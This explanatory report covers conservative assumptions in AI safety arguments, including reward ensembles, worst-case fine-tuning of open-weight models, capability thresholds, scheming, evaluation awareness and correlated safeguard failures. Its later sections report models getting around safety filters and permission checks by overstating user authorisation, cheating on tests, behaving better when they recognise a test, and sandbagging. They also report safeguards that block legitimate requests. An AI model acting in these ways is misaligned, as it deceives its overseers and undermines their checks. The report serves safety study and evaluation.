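Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported this weakness later in 2023, in *Helping or Herding?*. Ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because their members shared some errors. Ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining, when a model learns from general text, did better than those whose members differed only in the final training. A reviewer should therefore ask how the members differ, because five copies with different random seeds may be little more informative than one.

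"Overrate" also has no meaning unless the members share a zero point. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) shows that adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt leaves the policy update unchanged. This holds for a single reward model, but when the members of an ensemble have different constants, the lowest score can come from the same member every time, and the others then give no protection. Different constants can also change which answer the disagreement penalty favors. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and the two hypotheses in the table above, B scores 1.375 and A scores 0.375. After adding 10 to both rewards under hypothesis 2, A still scores 0.375 but B scores −8.625.

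Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by training each member so that the two scores in a pair sum to nearly zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) sets the zero point more explicitly, at the typical recorded answer. Before taking the minimum, it subtracts from each member's score that member's average score for recorded answers to the same prompt, using answers the member did not train on.

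This makes the scores comparable, but it also makes a pessimistic rule default to whatever answer was common in the data. Suppose the options are to comply with a doubtful request or refuse it. If 90% of the recorded answers complied, the worst-case scores are −0.2 for complying and −1.8 for refusing, so the rule selects compliance. If 90% refused, the figures swap and the rule selects refusal, even though the preferences are the same. A developer who wants refusal to be the safe default has to set it as the reference for such requests. Reviewers can test for this by adding different constants to the members' scores and checking whether the chosen answers change.

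### Predicting where people will go

A robot that shares a space with people can avoid modelling their preferences by planning for every movement they could physically make. If a pedestrian can move at up to 2 metres per second, the robot plans a path that stays more than 2 metres from the pedestrian's current position one second from now, and more than 6 metres from it three seconds from now. As long as the assumed top speed is right and the robot can follow its plan, it will not drive into anyone.

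But the second circle covers 113 square metres, and four such circles have a larger combined area than a hall measuring 20 metres by 20. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how, once a crowd is dense enough, the planner judges every way forward to be unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours. The bound on collisions while moving may be true, but a stationary robot can also do harm.

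Trautman and Krause argued that better forecasts of each person would not solve this. Even if the robot knew exactly where everyone would walk if it weren't there, those paths could still block every gap. People get through crowds because others make room for them, so they had the robot predict its own path and everyone else's together. This gets the robot moving, but avoiding collisions now depends on people cooperating. Someone looking at a phone will not step aside, and a safety argument needs evidence of how often that happens and what the robot does when it does.

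In 2018 Jaime Fisac and colleagues proposed a different compromise in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. The robot predicts movement with the noisy-choice model, but treats $b$ as a measure of how well the model currently fits the person. It updates its belief about $b$ after every step. The predictions stay narrow while the person moves as expected. If the person departs from the model, $b$ falls and the predictions spread out, so the robot keeps its distance. They demonstrated the method with a quadcopter flying around a person.

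In an invented example, a pedestrian seems to be heading for a door, and stepping towards it is worth 2 more than stepping aside. The robot initially gives equal probability to $b = 2$ and $b = 0.1$.

| What the robot has seen | Probability of $b = 2$ | Predicted chance that the next step is sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 23% |
| Three steps towards the door | 85% | 8% |
| Then one step sideways | 19% | 37% |

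The robot widens its predictions only after the person first does something unexpected, so it has to keep enough distance to stay safe when that happens. A long spell of predictable behaviour makes the robot slower to adjust. After twenty steps towards the door, it assigns such a high probability to $b = 2$ that the person must take four sideways steps in a row before $b = 0.1$ becomes more likely. The developer can prevent this by having the robot assume a small chance that the person's behaviour has just changed. If the robot assumes a 2% chance before each step that $b$ has been redrawn with equal probabilities, two sideways steps are enough.

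Even $b = 0$, the least rational setting, is not the worst case. After nine steps of one metre, a person who picks directions at random will typically be about three metres from where they started, while a person walking straight to a door that the robot doesn't know about will be nine metres away. For a robot planning several steps ahead, the random walker is therefore the optimistic assumption, and only the full circle of possible movement contains both people. A developer can use the narrower predictions to choose a route and keep the full circle for the last second or so, when the robot must still be able to stop or swerve. The developer should test the narrower predictions on recordings of people whose destinations the model leaves out, and count how often they end up somewhere the robot had treated as clear.

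## Assuming the strongest adversary in red-team and capability tests

People who misuse an AI model try to cause harm, unlike pedestrians, who rarely try to make a robot hit them. A misaligned model might also try to cause harm. Developers therefore often test a model as if the most capable adversary they can imagine were using it, and argue that real use will be less dangerous than the test.

The simplest version is the inability argument, that a model is safe because it can't do the harm in question. In Clymer and colleagues' account, a red team first lists the ways in which users or the model could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained them. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that can't do them can't cause the catastrophe either. Testers remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it (train it further) on the tasks and give it tools. If it still fails, they conclude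 that nobody could use it to cause the catastrophe.

### Why testing gives a floor

Let $c(e)$ be how well the model can do the harmful task under conditions $e$, which include its tools, any extra training, the user's skill and the number of attempts. Let $E$ be all the conditions the model will meet in use. The inability argument needs a test at least as favourable to harm as any of them:

$$c(e_{\text{test}}) \ge c(e) \quad \text{for every } e \text{ in } E.$$

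Nobody knows which conditions bring out the most capability, so testers try some and report the highest score. Trying more conditions can raise that score but never lower it. Apart from noise, the result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, while the safety argument requires an upper bound.

Suppose each way of setting up a model has an independent 0.1% chance of unlocking a dangerous skill. Testers who try 200 ways will miss the skill 82% of the time, while users who together try 10,000 will almost certainly find it. The test result is therefore only a lower bound on what users can get the model to do. To treat it as an upper bound, the developer needs a separate reason to think that no user will do better than the testers, such as evidence that scores stopped rising long before testing ended.

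The proxy tasks also need a justification. If people could cause the harm without the skill that a task measures, failing the task doesn't show that the model is safe, and the claimed bound may be false. If the task is much easier than causing the harm, a harmless model may pass it, and a developer who withholds the model for that reason may be over-cautious.

The condition is hardest to meet for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can patch or withdraw a closed model but can't recall published weights. For open-weight models, $E$ therefore includes tools and training methods that nobody has invented yet.

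### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Other developers had usually reported how often their released models refused harmful requests. Those refusal rates are weak evidence of how a model will behave after someone retrains it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that safeguards on open-weight models are much easier to remove.

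Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an adversary with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing. They then used reinforcement learning to improve its biology and cybersecurity skills, and gave it a web browser and other tools.

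Removing refusals had a large effect. On one set of written biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human expert baseline. But the retrained version scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on every internal biology test except one, where it led by one point. On outside tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. The extra cybersecurity training made little difference, and no model completed any of the simulated network exercises without hints.

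OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology means meaningfully helping novices to create a known threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model didn't reach High either, and OpenAI released the gpt-oss models.

The study is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but its result is still only a lower bound on the model's maximum capability. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of that maximum because their training sets were small, their tools were basic and they did no further pretraining. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking exercises. They thought making so many attempts would be feasible in some settings but would deter adversaries in others, so the number of attempts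 is also an assumption about the adversary.

METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and did not judge whether releasing the weights was wise. One of its concerns was the threshold for High. o3 was close to High and had beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests, so the claim that it was below High depended heavily on the fourth, which tested finding errors in laboratory protocols. METR asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but didn't share them. Readers can therefore tell that the retrained model was roughly level with o3, but not how close either model was to being dangerous.

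METR also noted that the study's range left out an adversary with few resources who builds on someone else's retraining. A biology start-up might do major retraining for its own purposes and publish the new weights, which such an adversary could then use. If that is plausible, the bound fails the condition that the truth must lie inside the range considered.

Casper and colleagues add that fine-tuning is only one way to tamper with a model. A safeguard that resists one kind of tampering can fail against another, and testing every variation would take too much compute. They knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of hostile fine-tuning before release.

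Wallace and colleagues also claimed that gpt-oss would add little to the danger from open-weight models already available. They hadn't retrained the rival models, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. That error is conservative when estimating the risk added by one release, but it doesn't limit the total risk. If each new model may score three points above the highest existing one on some scale of danger, ten successive releases can raise the level by thirty points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

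### What happened in the laboratory

A pessimistic reading of test scores can also overstate the danger. By 2025 the best models were outperforming experts on several written biology tests, which suggested that a novice using one might do laboratory work that previously required training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory.

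In one trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks without instruction. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The main measure was the share of participants who completed a core sequence of three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
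|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| Prediction by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.25 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Only nine people completed the sequence, so the result is imprecise. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the predicted 2.25. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

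The trial still gives good reason to doubt that a model with a high test score gives similarly high practical help. The written tests use questions phrased by experts, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect technical details, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

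Anyone who took the test scores as a measure of how much these models actually helped these novices would have been too pessimistic. Whether they were also over-cautious depends on their response. Restricting access to a useful model on that basis could have done more harm than it prevented, while ordering a laboratory trial would have been sensible.

Treating the 1.4 as an upper bound would be the opposite mistake. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, because better tools and more practised users could get more out of a model. The trial also ended in August 2025, and developers have released much more capable models since.

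### Margins below a threshold

Because tests give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, a cautious developer acts before the measured score reaches the level considered dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) recommends this kind of safety margin because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

Let $T$ be the dangerous level and $m$ the margin, so that the developer adds safeguards once a score reaches $T - m$. Let $u$ be the most by which the tests could understate capability, and $g$ the most by which capability could grow before the next test. A model that scores just below the trigger is sure to stay below $T$ only if

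$$m \ge u + g.$$

Suppose the dangerous level is 60 and the trigger is 50. If the tests understate capability by at most 4 points and better tools add at most 5 before the next test, a model that scores 49 can reach at most 58. If a new tool adds 12 points instead, the model could reach 65 without triggering a safeguard. The usual evidence for the limit on gains from better tools is how much earlier models improved, which is a guide only if progress continues smoothly. A margin can protect against an unexpected jump only if somebody can limit the jump's size.

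Jumps in capability are likely where one weakness holds back many strengths. If a harmful project requires both technical analysis and good judgement, and a model scores 9 out of 10 on analysis but 3 on judgement, the project may go no better than a 3. Improving the analysis changes little, but a user or a new training method that supplies the judgement could raise the result to 9 at once. Even steady improvement can look sudden when a task has many steps. A model that succeeds at each of ten steps 80% of the time completes the whole task 11% of the time, but at 95% per step it does so 60% of the time.

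Anthropic's decisions in 2026 show how hard it can be to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 means a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. CB-2 means it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as past CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion about CB-2 "with some uncertainty", and in November the company decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed that threshold either.

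An independent review by MCNAIR found that the September decision rested mostly on the model's failures in exercises with human participants, where it lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas. The threshold had also changed, and in August the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording covered only whether a model could substitute for scarce experts. He thought this was a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring other routes to the same harm.

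Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the November decision, but he expected that somebody would eventually find a way around the models' usual failures, and he wasn't convinced that Anthropic's method would catch that change in advance. The results he quotes support this worry, because they suggest that fixing one weakness could produce a jump in capability. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without AI would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, but no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

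A developer can look for such a jump by supplying the missing skill during the test, for example by having an expert choose among the model's ideas. If the results improve sharply, the developer should measure the margin from the assisted score. Mowshowitz also asks what number would have triggered the threshold. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how large the margin is or whether it is shrinking.

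The right margin depends on what protection remains after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers of open-weight models should set their triggers lower because they can't rely on monitoring or restricted access after release.

When a safety margin also determines which requests a system blocks, a wide margin blocks some harmless ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August because they were stopping too many legitimate requests. It continued to block areas such as virology and toxicology. The following month, Anthropic chose a wider margin for cybersecurity because the next model was more capable, and accepted that its filters would block some harmless work. In both cases, the company weighed caution against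 blocking legitimate requests, and it reached different answers in the two fields. Neither decision shows that the earlier setting gave a false bound.

### The competent schemer

Some safety arguments assume the worst about the model's aims as well as its abilities. They treat it as a competent and consistent schemer that always pursues a hidden goal and pretends to cooperate whenever that helps. Clymer and colleagues describe arguments that "conservatively assume" some models and users follow their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe.

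This assumption is attractive because it removes the need to determine a model's aims, which nobody can yet do reliably. If a model trying its hardest to cause harm can't succeed, a model with milder aims can't either. The assumption also accounts for the danger Shlegeris described, of a system searching for whatever its overseers have missed.

Treating a schemer as the worst case is sound when no course of action leads to the harm, because a schemer could do anything a clumsy model does. But it fails when the argument depends on what a schemer would choose. Suppose a developer argues that a schemer wouldn't delete a customer's data, because the engineers would notice and retire it. A clumsy model may still delete the data after misreading an instruction. If it does this once in 10,000 tasks, it will cause about 100 deletions in a million tasks, when the developer's argument implied there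 would be none. Likewise, when an evaluation treats the model as a hostile insider, giving that adversary every advantage doesn't make it the most dangerous case.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, accept that every safety argument simplifies. They suggest a useful standard for each simplification, which is whether it is "true enough" for the decision. In one of their trial cases, a fictional robotics company wants an AI agent to write code for its products, and the danger is scheming. The assumption that the agent is a competent schemer may be true enough for deciding whether it could hide a dangerous flaw in the code, but it helps little in estimating how many ordinary mistakes would reach the robots.

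Much of the misbehaviour that developers report doesn't look like competent scheming. While monitoring Mythos 5.1 in internal use, Anthropic found cases of the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. They were aimed at finishing the user's task, and the company found no long-term deception. A rate just under 0.01% would still mean almost 10,000 cases in a hundred million outputs.

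Models also cheat to get a better score. Suppose a company tests two AI agents and finds that one cheats in 1% of runs and the other in 60%. If the company instead assumed that every model always cheats, it would have a correct upper bound on cheating but no reason to prefer the first agent.

A low rate of cheating isn't evidence against scheming, because a competent schemer would avoid cheating wherever it might be caught. A high rate isn't good evidence for scheming either, since a model that only seeks a high score would cheat too. The two kinds of model need different tests, because hiding the scoring rule or rewarding an honest report of failure might change a score-seeker's behaviour without changing a schemer's plans.

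Cheating also distorts capability tests, and whether the error is conservative depends on how the developer uses the result. A model that finds the answers online looks more capable than it is. In an inability argument, this errs on the safe side by exaggerating the danger. If the developer is choosing a model to screen code for sabotage, the inflated score overstates the monitor's reliability, and the bound on risk may be false. Wallace and colleagues blocked websites that contained solutions to their hacking exercises and saw no cheating through the browser.

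### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one example of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The International AI Safety Report found in 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

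Recognising a test can also change how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned being tested, and experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so the researchers couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

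Suppose a model recognises a share $q$ of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves at a rate $r$ in the rest. The measured rate is then $(1-q)\,r$, so

$$r = \frac{\text{measured rate}}{1-q}.$$

A measured rate of 0.4% would mean a true rate of 0.8% if the model recognised half of the tests, 4% if it recognised 90%, and 40% if it recognised 99%. To get an upper bound, the analyst must use the largest plausible $q$ and assume that the model behaves no worse in real use than in tests it doesn't recognise. As with correlated tests, running more of the same tests doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the measured rate more precise but doesn't help estimate $q$.

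Developers often estimate $q$ by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. This gives another lower bound, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, so the absence of such remarks is weaker evidence that it didn't recognise the test. A better check is to replay tasks from real use alongside the tests and see whether the model, or another of similar ability, can tell them apart. If not, the model's good behaviour in the tests is more likely to carry over to real use.

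None of this requires a hidden goal. A score-seeking model has good reason to behave well when it expects to be graded, and may be careless when it doesn't. A model can also mistake a real situation for an exercise and do damage it would otherwise have avoided. The schemer assumption leaves out that mistake, because a competent schemer would know the situation was real.

A capability test can mislead if the model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does worse than it can. If a schemer sandbagged perfectly, a dangerous model would get the same low score as a harmless one. Assuming perfect sandbagging therefore gives a bound that holds for every model but doesn't help a developer choose between them. Fine-tuning can help, because it rewards the model for succeeding. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, trained models to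 hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the skill without the password. Those models weren't trying to resist the training, so a developer who relies on fine-tuning to rule out sandbagging still has to explain why its own model wouldn't resist.

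## Combining several conservative assumptions

A complete safety argument usually combines several pessimistic assumptions about the model, the tests and the people who use the system. The combination may not be conservative even if each assumption is conservative on its own.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI adviser and doesn't know how often the AI will make mistakes or whether staff will follow its advice. These invented figures give the chance of serious harm to a patient:

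| | Staff follow the advice | Staff ignore the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes the usual number of errors | 1% | 3% |
| AI makes more errors | 4% | 3% |

The baseline risk is 1%. More errors would raise it to 4%, and staff ignoring the advice would raise it to 3%, because patients would lose the benefit of good advice. Each assumption looks pessimistic on its own, but an analyst who makes both calculates a risk of only 3%, since errors that staff ignore do no harm. If the hospital accepts risks up to 3.5%, it will approve a system whose real risk may be 4%.

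Setting every input to its pessimistic value is sure to give the highest risk only if making any one input more pessimistic never lowers the risk, whatever the values of the others. That condition fails here because ignoring the advice raises the risk when the AI is good and lowers it when the AI is bad.

An analyst who changed one input at a time would have found the 4%, but that method fails when one safeguard can make up for the loss of another. If losing either an alarm or a night nurse raises the risk from 1% to 1.2%, and losing both raises it to 15%, an analyst who removes them one at a time will report a maximum risk of 1.2%.

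### Two lines of evidence with a shared weakness

Engineers often support one claim with two different arguments, called legs, in the hope that each will make up for the other's weaknesses. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) shows why one leg may not be enough. Suppose a run of clean tests gives 99% confidence in a claim, provided that the tests are independent and represent real use. If the assessor is only 99% sure that they meet those conditions, and the claim may be false whenever they don't, the doubt about the claim could be as high as 0.99 × 1% + 1%, or about 2%. As with tests that may be unable to detect a problem, running more tests of the same kind can't bring this limit below 1%.

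A second leg might help, but the two legs can share a weakness. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which uncertain facts directly affect which others. One leg is testing. The other is verification, a formal check that the program matches its specification, which is the written description of what it should do. Their network has these links:

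- The specification affects the system's failure rate, because a system built to a faulty specification is likely to be worse.
- The specification also affects the test oracle, which is whatever decides if a test result is right. People who misunderstood the task may get both wrong.
- The failure rate and the oracle together determine the test results.
- The failure rate and the specification together determine whether verification succeeds.

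Littlewood and Wright studied an argument with two legs, testing and verification, for the claim that a system fails at most 1 time in 1,000. They assumed that a faulty test oracle never reports a failure and that verification against a faulty specification always succeeds. These conservative assumptions give bad systems the best possible chance of passing.

In one example, an expert starts out almost certain of the claim and then sees 17,921 clean tests:

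| | Before testing | After 17,921 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the claim | 99.6% | 66.8% |
| Chance that the oracle is faulty | 0.6% | 46.6% |
| Chance that the specification is faulty | 0.4% | 33.3% |

As with clustered tests, the clean run could mean that the system is very reliable or that the oracle is missing failures. This expert expected a system built to a correct specification to fail about 1 time in 2,500. Such a system easily meets the target, but it should still fail about seven times in 17,921 tests. With a working oracle, the chance of seeing no failures was therefore only about 0.7%, whereas a faulty oracle was certain to report none, so the clean run suggested that the oracle was faulty. The expert also believed that most faulty oracles come with faulty specifications, and that faulty specifications lead to bad systems, so doubting the oracle gave the expert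 reason to doubt the system too.

The result depends on the link between the two faults. If the expert had kept the same probability for each fault but treated the faults as unrelated, the same tests would have raised confidence to about 99.8%.

The assumption about the oracle could also be more pessimistic. Under this assumption, a faulty oracle never reports a failure, so it passes good systems as well as bad ones. If it instead hid the failures of bad systems and raised false alarms about good ones, confidence would fall to about 62%. Littlewood and Wright were tentative about calling their assumptions conservative.

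Successful verification can have the same effect. In another of their examples, it cuts confidence from 99.97% to 77.1%, because success is unlikely if the specification is correct but certain if it is faulty. In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues found similar reversals in legal and archaeological evidence, where unanimous support can reduce confidence once people allow for a hidden systematic failure.

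The most surprising result concerns two legs that each raise confidence when used alone:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim | Chance that the specification is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 0.03% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% | 3.9% |
| 10,006 clean tests | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| Both | 96.7% | 3.7% |

Adding successful verification to the clean tests lowers confidence from 99.96% to 96.7%. The tests had already removed almost all the doubt except for the case where the specification and the oracle are both faulty, which neither leg can detect. The expert thought that only about 1% of systems built to a correct specification were perfect, and that imperfect ones would almost never pass verification. Verification was therefore unlikely to succeed unless the specification was faulty, so its success made the undetectable case about ninety times more probable.

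Littlewood and Wright caution that such beliefs may be unrealistic. This expert was 99.97% sure that the specification was correct, yet gave substantial weight to systems that fail on almost every demand. They take no position on whether real experts would ever be in this situation. Their examples prove that a second supportive leg can reduce confidence, but don't show how often it does.

In a more ordinary example, the second leg helps. Testing or verification alone leaves a 12% doubt, and together they leave 4.5%. Even here, an assessor who assumed the legs were independent would have multiplied the two doubts and claimed too low a figure, 1.4%. In another example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the final doubt depends heavily on whether the oracle is wrong in the same cases. The doubt is 0.022% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, and 9.8%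 if it is always wrong in those cases.

An AI developer can create this kind of link by using one written policy both to train a model and to instruct the automated grader that marks its answers. If the policy leaves out a type of harm, the model may give answers that cause it, and the grader will pass them. A second grader with the same instructions adds little evidence of safety, however many answers it checks. A grader whose instructions come from people who haven't seen the policy would be a better second source of evidence.

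### Safeguards that fail together

Developers also combine safeguards, so that a harmful request that gets past one may be stopped by another. Suppose there are three layers and each fails 10% of the time. The total risk depends on how their failures overlap and on which combination of failures causes harm:

| Harm occurs if | Independent failures | Fully correlated failures | Worst possible overlap |
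|---|---|---|---|
| All three layers fail | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| At least two fail | 2.8% | 10% | 15% |
| At least one fails | 27.1% | 10% | 30% |

The top row applies to three filters used in sequence, because a request has to get past all of them. The bottom row applies to an emergency procedure in which staff must notice an attack, confirm it and cut off access, because missing any one step defeats the procedure. Full correlation between failures is the worst case for the filters but the best case for the procedure. An analyst who assumes it for both because it seems cautious will understate the risk that the procedure fails by a factor of up to three.

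The middle row applies to three monitors that decide by majority vote. The risk is highest when the monitors always fail in pairs, with each pair failing 5% of the time, rather than when their failures are independent or fully correlated.

If layer $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, these limits hold however the failures are related:

$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; P(\text{at least one fails}) \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_i p_i\Big), \qquad P(\text{all fail}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i.$$

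The chance that at least one layer fails equals the sum of the layers' failure rates when no two layers ever fail together. An analyst who uses the limits needs correct failure rates for each layer in the conditions of use, but no evidence about dependence between layers. Claiming a lower figure requires evidence that the failures overlap in a way that lowers the risk.

Layers can fail together even if nothing connects them, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose 10% of requests are hard, and each of three filters misses 91% of the hard requests but only 1% of the easy ones. Each filter then misses 10% overall. Even if the filters err independently on any given request, all three miss about 7.5% of requests, which is 75 times the 0.1% expected from independent layers. An attacker who sends only hard requests gets past all three 75% of the time.

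Measurements suggest that this is common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs people had written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. It also describes a newer study by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve AI models solve 224 programming problems. Different models' programs failed the same tests so often that a majority vote among five gave less than half the improvement it would have given with independent failures.

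Safeguards on AI models show the same pattern. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes tests of defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In all fifteen pairs that the researchers could measure, the two defences tended to fail together, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. Most of the association disappeared once the researchers accounted for the difficulty of the prompts. If two layers each fail 10% of the time, both fail 3.7% of the time at a correlation of 0.30 and 7.8% at 0.75, compared with 1% if they were independent. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that attacking each defence separately doesn't measure how often they fail together. Testers have to run each prompt through all the layers, because in use every layer receives the same prompt.

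In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) also ask whether failures are correlated, in this case the failures of methods for aligning AI. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if their failures are independent and 10% if they are fully correlated. To see which is closer to the truth, they assessed seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail.

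Three of the cheapest methods turned out to share almost all their weaknesses. These were learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. By Dung and Mai's assessment, all three could fail if:

- capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- models learn to deceive early in training
- narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly
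- judging an answer is not much easier than producing one
- good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations.

A more promising pair is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which directly changes a model's internal activity. Only the last condition clearly threatens both. But nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model or that the two methods can be combined successfully.

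Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and calculating a correlation from their table of shared weaknesses would also require knowing how likely each condition is and how often each method fails when it holds. The table is still useful for finding the condition that limits the whole set of methods. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a condition that defeats every layer, and each layer's total chance of failure is 10%. If the layers fail independently when that condition is absent, the chance that all of them fail is 5.01% with three layers and 5.00% with ten, so the seven extra layers barely reduce the risk.

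For the same reason, a less reliable safeguard can be the better addition. Suppose an existing filter misses 10% of attacks. Adding a filter that misses 5%, all of which the old one also misses, lowers the combined miss rate to 5%. Adding one that misses 20%, independently of the old filter, lowers it to 2%. A developer who compared the new filters only by their individual miss rates would pick the wrong one.

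### Adding up the doubts

A safety argument is often like the emergency procedure, because it fails if any necessary step fails. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that an AI system would not help people carry out cyberattacks. That part is the claim that the company could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This depends on detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five, and shutting down the system within one more. The argument has seven components, counting the reasoning that connects these claims to each other and to their evidence.

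If $c_i$ is the confidence in component $i$, there are two simple ways to combine them:

$$\text{sum of doubts: } 1 - \sum_i (1 - c_i) \qquad\qquad \text{product: } \prod_i c_i.$$

The illustrative confidences included 60%, 90% and 80% for how well the evidence supported the three main claims. With these confidences, the product gave 20%, while the sum of doubts gave a negative lower limit, which the researchers rounded up to 0. Confidence in any claim is at least 0, so that limit gives a decision-maker no information.

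The sum of the doubts is an upper bound on the chance that at least one component fails, however the doubts are related, although Barrett and colleagues say that it assumes independence. For example, if three layers each fail 10% of the time, the chance of at least one failure can't exceed 30%. The sum is exact when no two components can fail together. Multiplying the chances that each component holds does assume independence. The product is a cautious estimate of the chance that every component holds if failures tend to coincide, but it is too high if they tend to occur at different times.

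Barrett and colleagues note that the same team and budget may support detection, revision and shutdown. A budget cut could weaken all three at once. But if the team has a fixed number of hours, more time spent on detection leaves less for the other two, and failures of the three may then exclude one another.

The choice of method matters less as confidence rises:

| Confidence in each of seven components | Sum of doubts | Product | If all the doubts overlap |
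|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 48% | 90% |
| 95% | 65% | 70% | 95% |
| 99.3% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 99.3% |

The company needs about 99.3% confidence in every component to reach 95% overall by either method. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that confident in claims about future attacks, and the full safety case would have many more than seven components. At this level the two methods give nearly the same result, so an assessor loses very little by using the sum, which needs no argument about dependence.

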